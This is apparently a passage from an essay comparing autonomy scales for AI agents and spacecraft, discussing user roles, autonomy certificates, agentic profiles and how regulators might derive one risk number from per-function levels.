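No single role fits the user of an agent whose permissions differ by tool. The owner of the website agent is an approver when the agent spends money but closer to an observer when it edits a page. The labels can also mislead people who know a different scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists the five roles, in which the user is a consultant at level 3, alongside an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues, in which the AI is a consultant at level 2.

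Feng and colleagues count another AI agent as a possible user. An agent that takes every instruction from a second agent would therefore be at level 1, even if no person was watching either of them. A low level guarantees human control only if the user is human.

Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue autonomy certificates to tell other developers and agents how an agent behaves. This is a sensible use for a short label, but Anthropic argues that the model, the user and the product jointly determine how much autonomy an agent has in practice, and its data support this. A certificate based on Claude Code's original default would have been wrong for every session that a user ran without approvals. Certifying the highest level that a product's settings allow would avoid this error, but many products might then get the same label.

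### A ladder for spacecraft

In *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy*, Baker and Phillips (2025) use six levels modelled on those for cars and aircraft. At level 0, a spacecraft can do little by itself except switch to a safe mode when something goes wrong. At level 5, it sets its own mission plans and reports on request. They intend the scale for explaining spacecraft to lawmakers, officials and the public, for whom a familiar format probably matters more than precision.

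Even so, the scale covers more than one function. At level 3, the spacecraft handles faults without approval but needs approval for its mission plans. This is roughly level 7 for faults and level 5 for mission plans on the ten-level scale.

Baker and Phillips also add a separate scale for ground systems, because software there can take over the operators' work too. A mission might have a level 1 spacecraft and a level 4 ground system. The spacecraft would take all its commands from the ground, but software would issue most of them. Readers could not tell from the spacecraft's low level how much people were involved, and the same is true of an agent whose user is another agent.

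### One number for a regulator, a profile for a designer

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe agents along four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (roughly, how much an agent can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. They combine these into "agentic profiles", which range from narrow assistants to highly autonomous general-purpose systems and are meant to show which governance problems each class of agent raises. A narrow agent that trades shares unsupervised would need different rules from a general assistant that asks before every step, although neither is simply more advanced than the other.

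These profiles treat autonomy as a single dimension, so unlike a list of permissions, they wouldn't help a designer decide whether an agent should ask before deleting a file. The choice of dimensions is also open to dispute. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), which draws on 21 works, lists additional attributes, such as temporal coherence, which relates to an agent's memory.

A regulator often has to decide whether a rule applies to a system, and a single number with a cut-off makes that easier. Companies face the same problem with their own agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting agents by risk, adopts the five user roles as its measure of autonomy and requires stricter governance at higher levels.

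A regulator could get one number from a profile without adding up levels by listing the functions that can do serious harm and taking the highest level among them. Unlike a ranking by sums, this ranking stays the same if someone relabels the levels in the same order, as long as every function uses the same scale. If the list consists of running commands and spending money, the replication agent scores 7 and the website agent scores 5. If it includes only spending money, they score 1 and 5, and the order reverses. Someone therefore still has to look at the separate functions to decide which ones should count.
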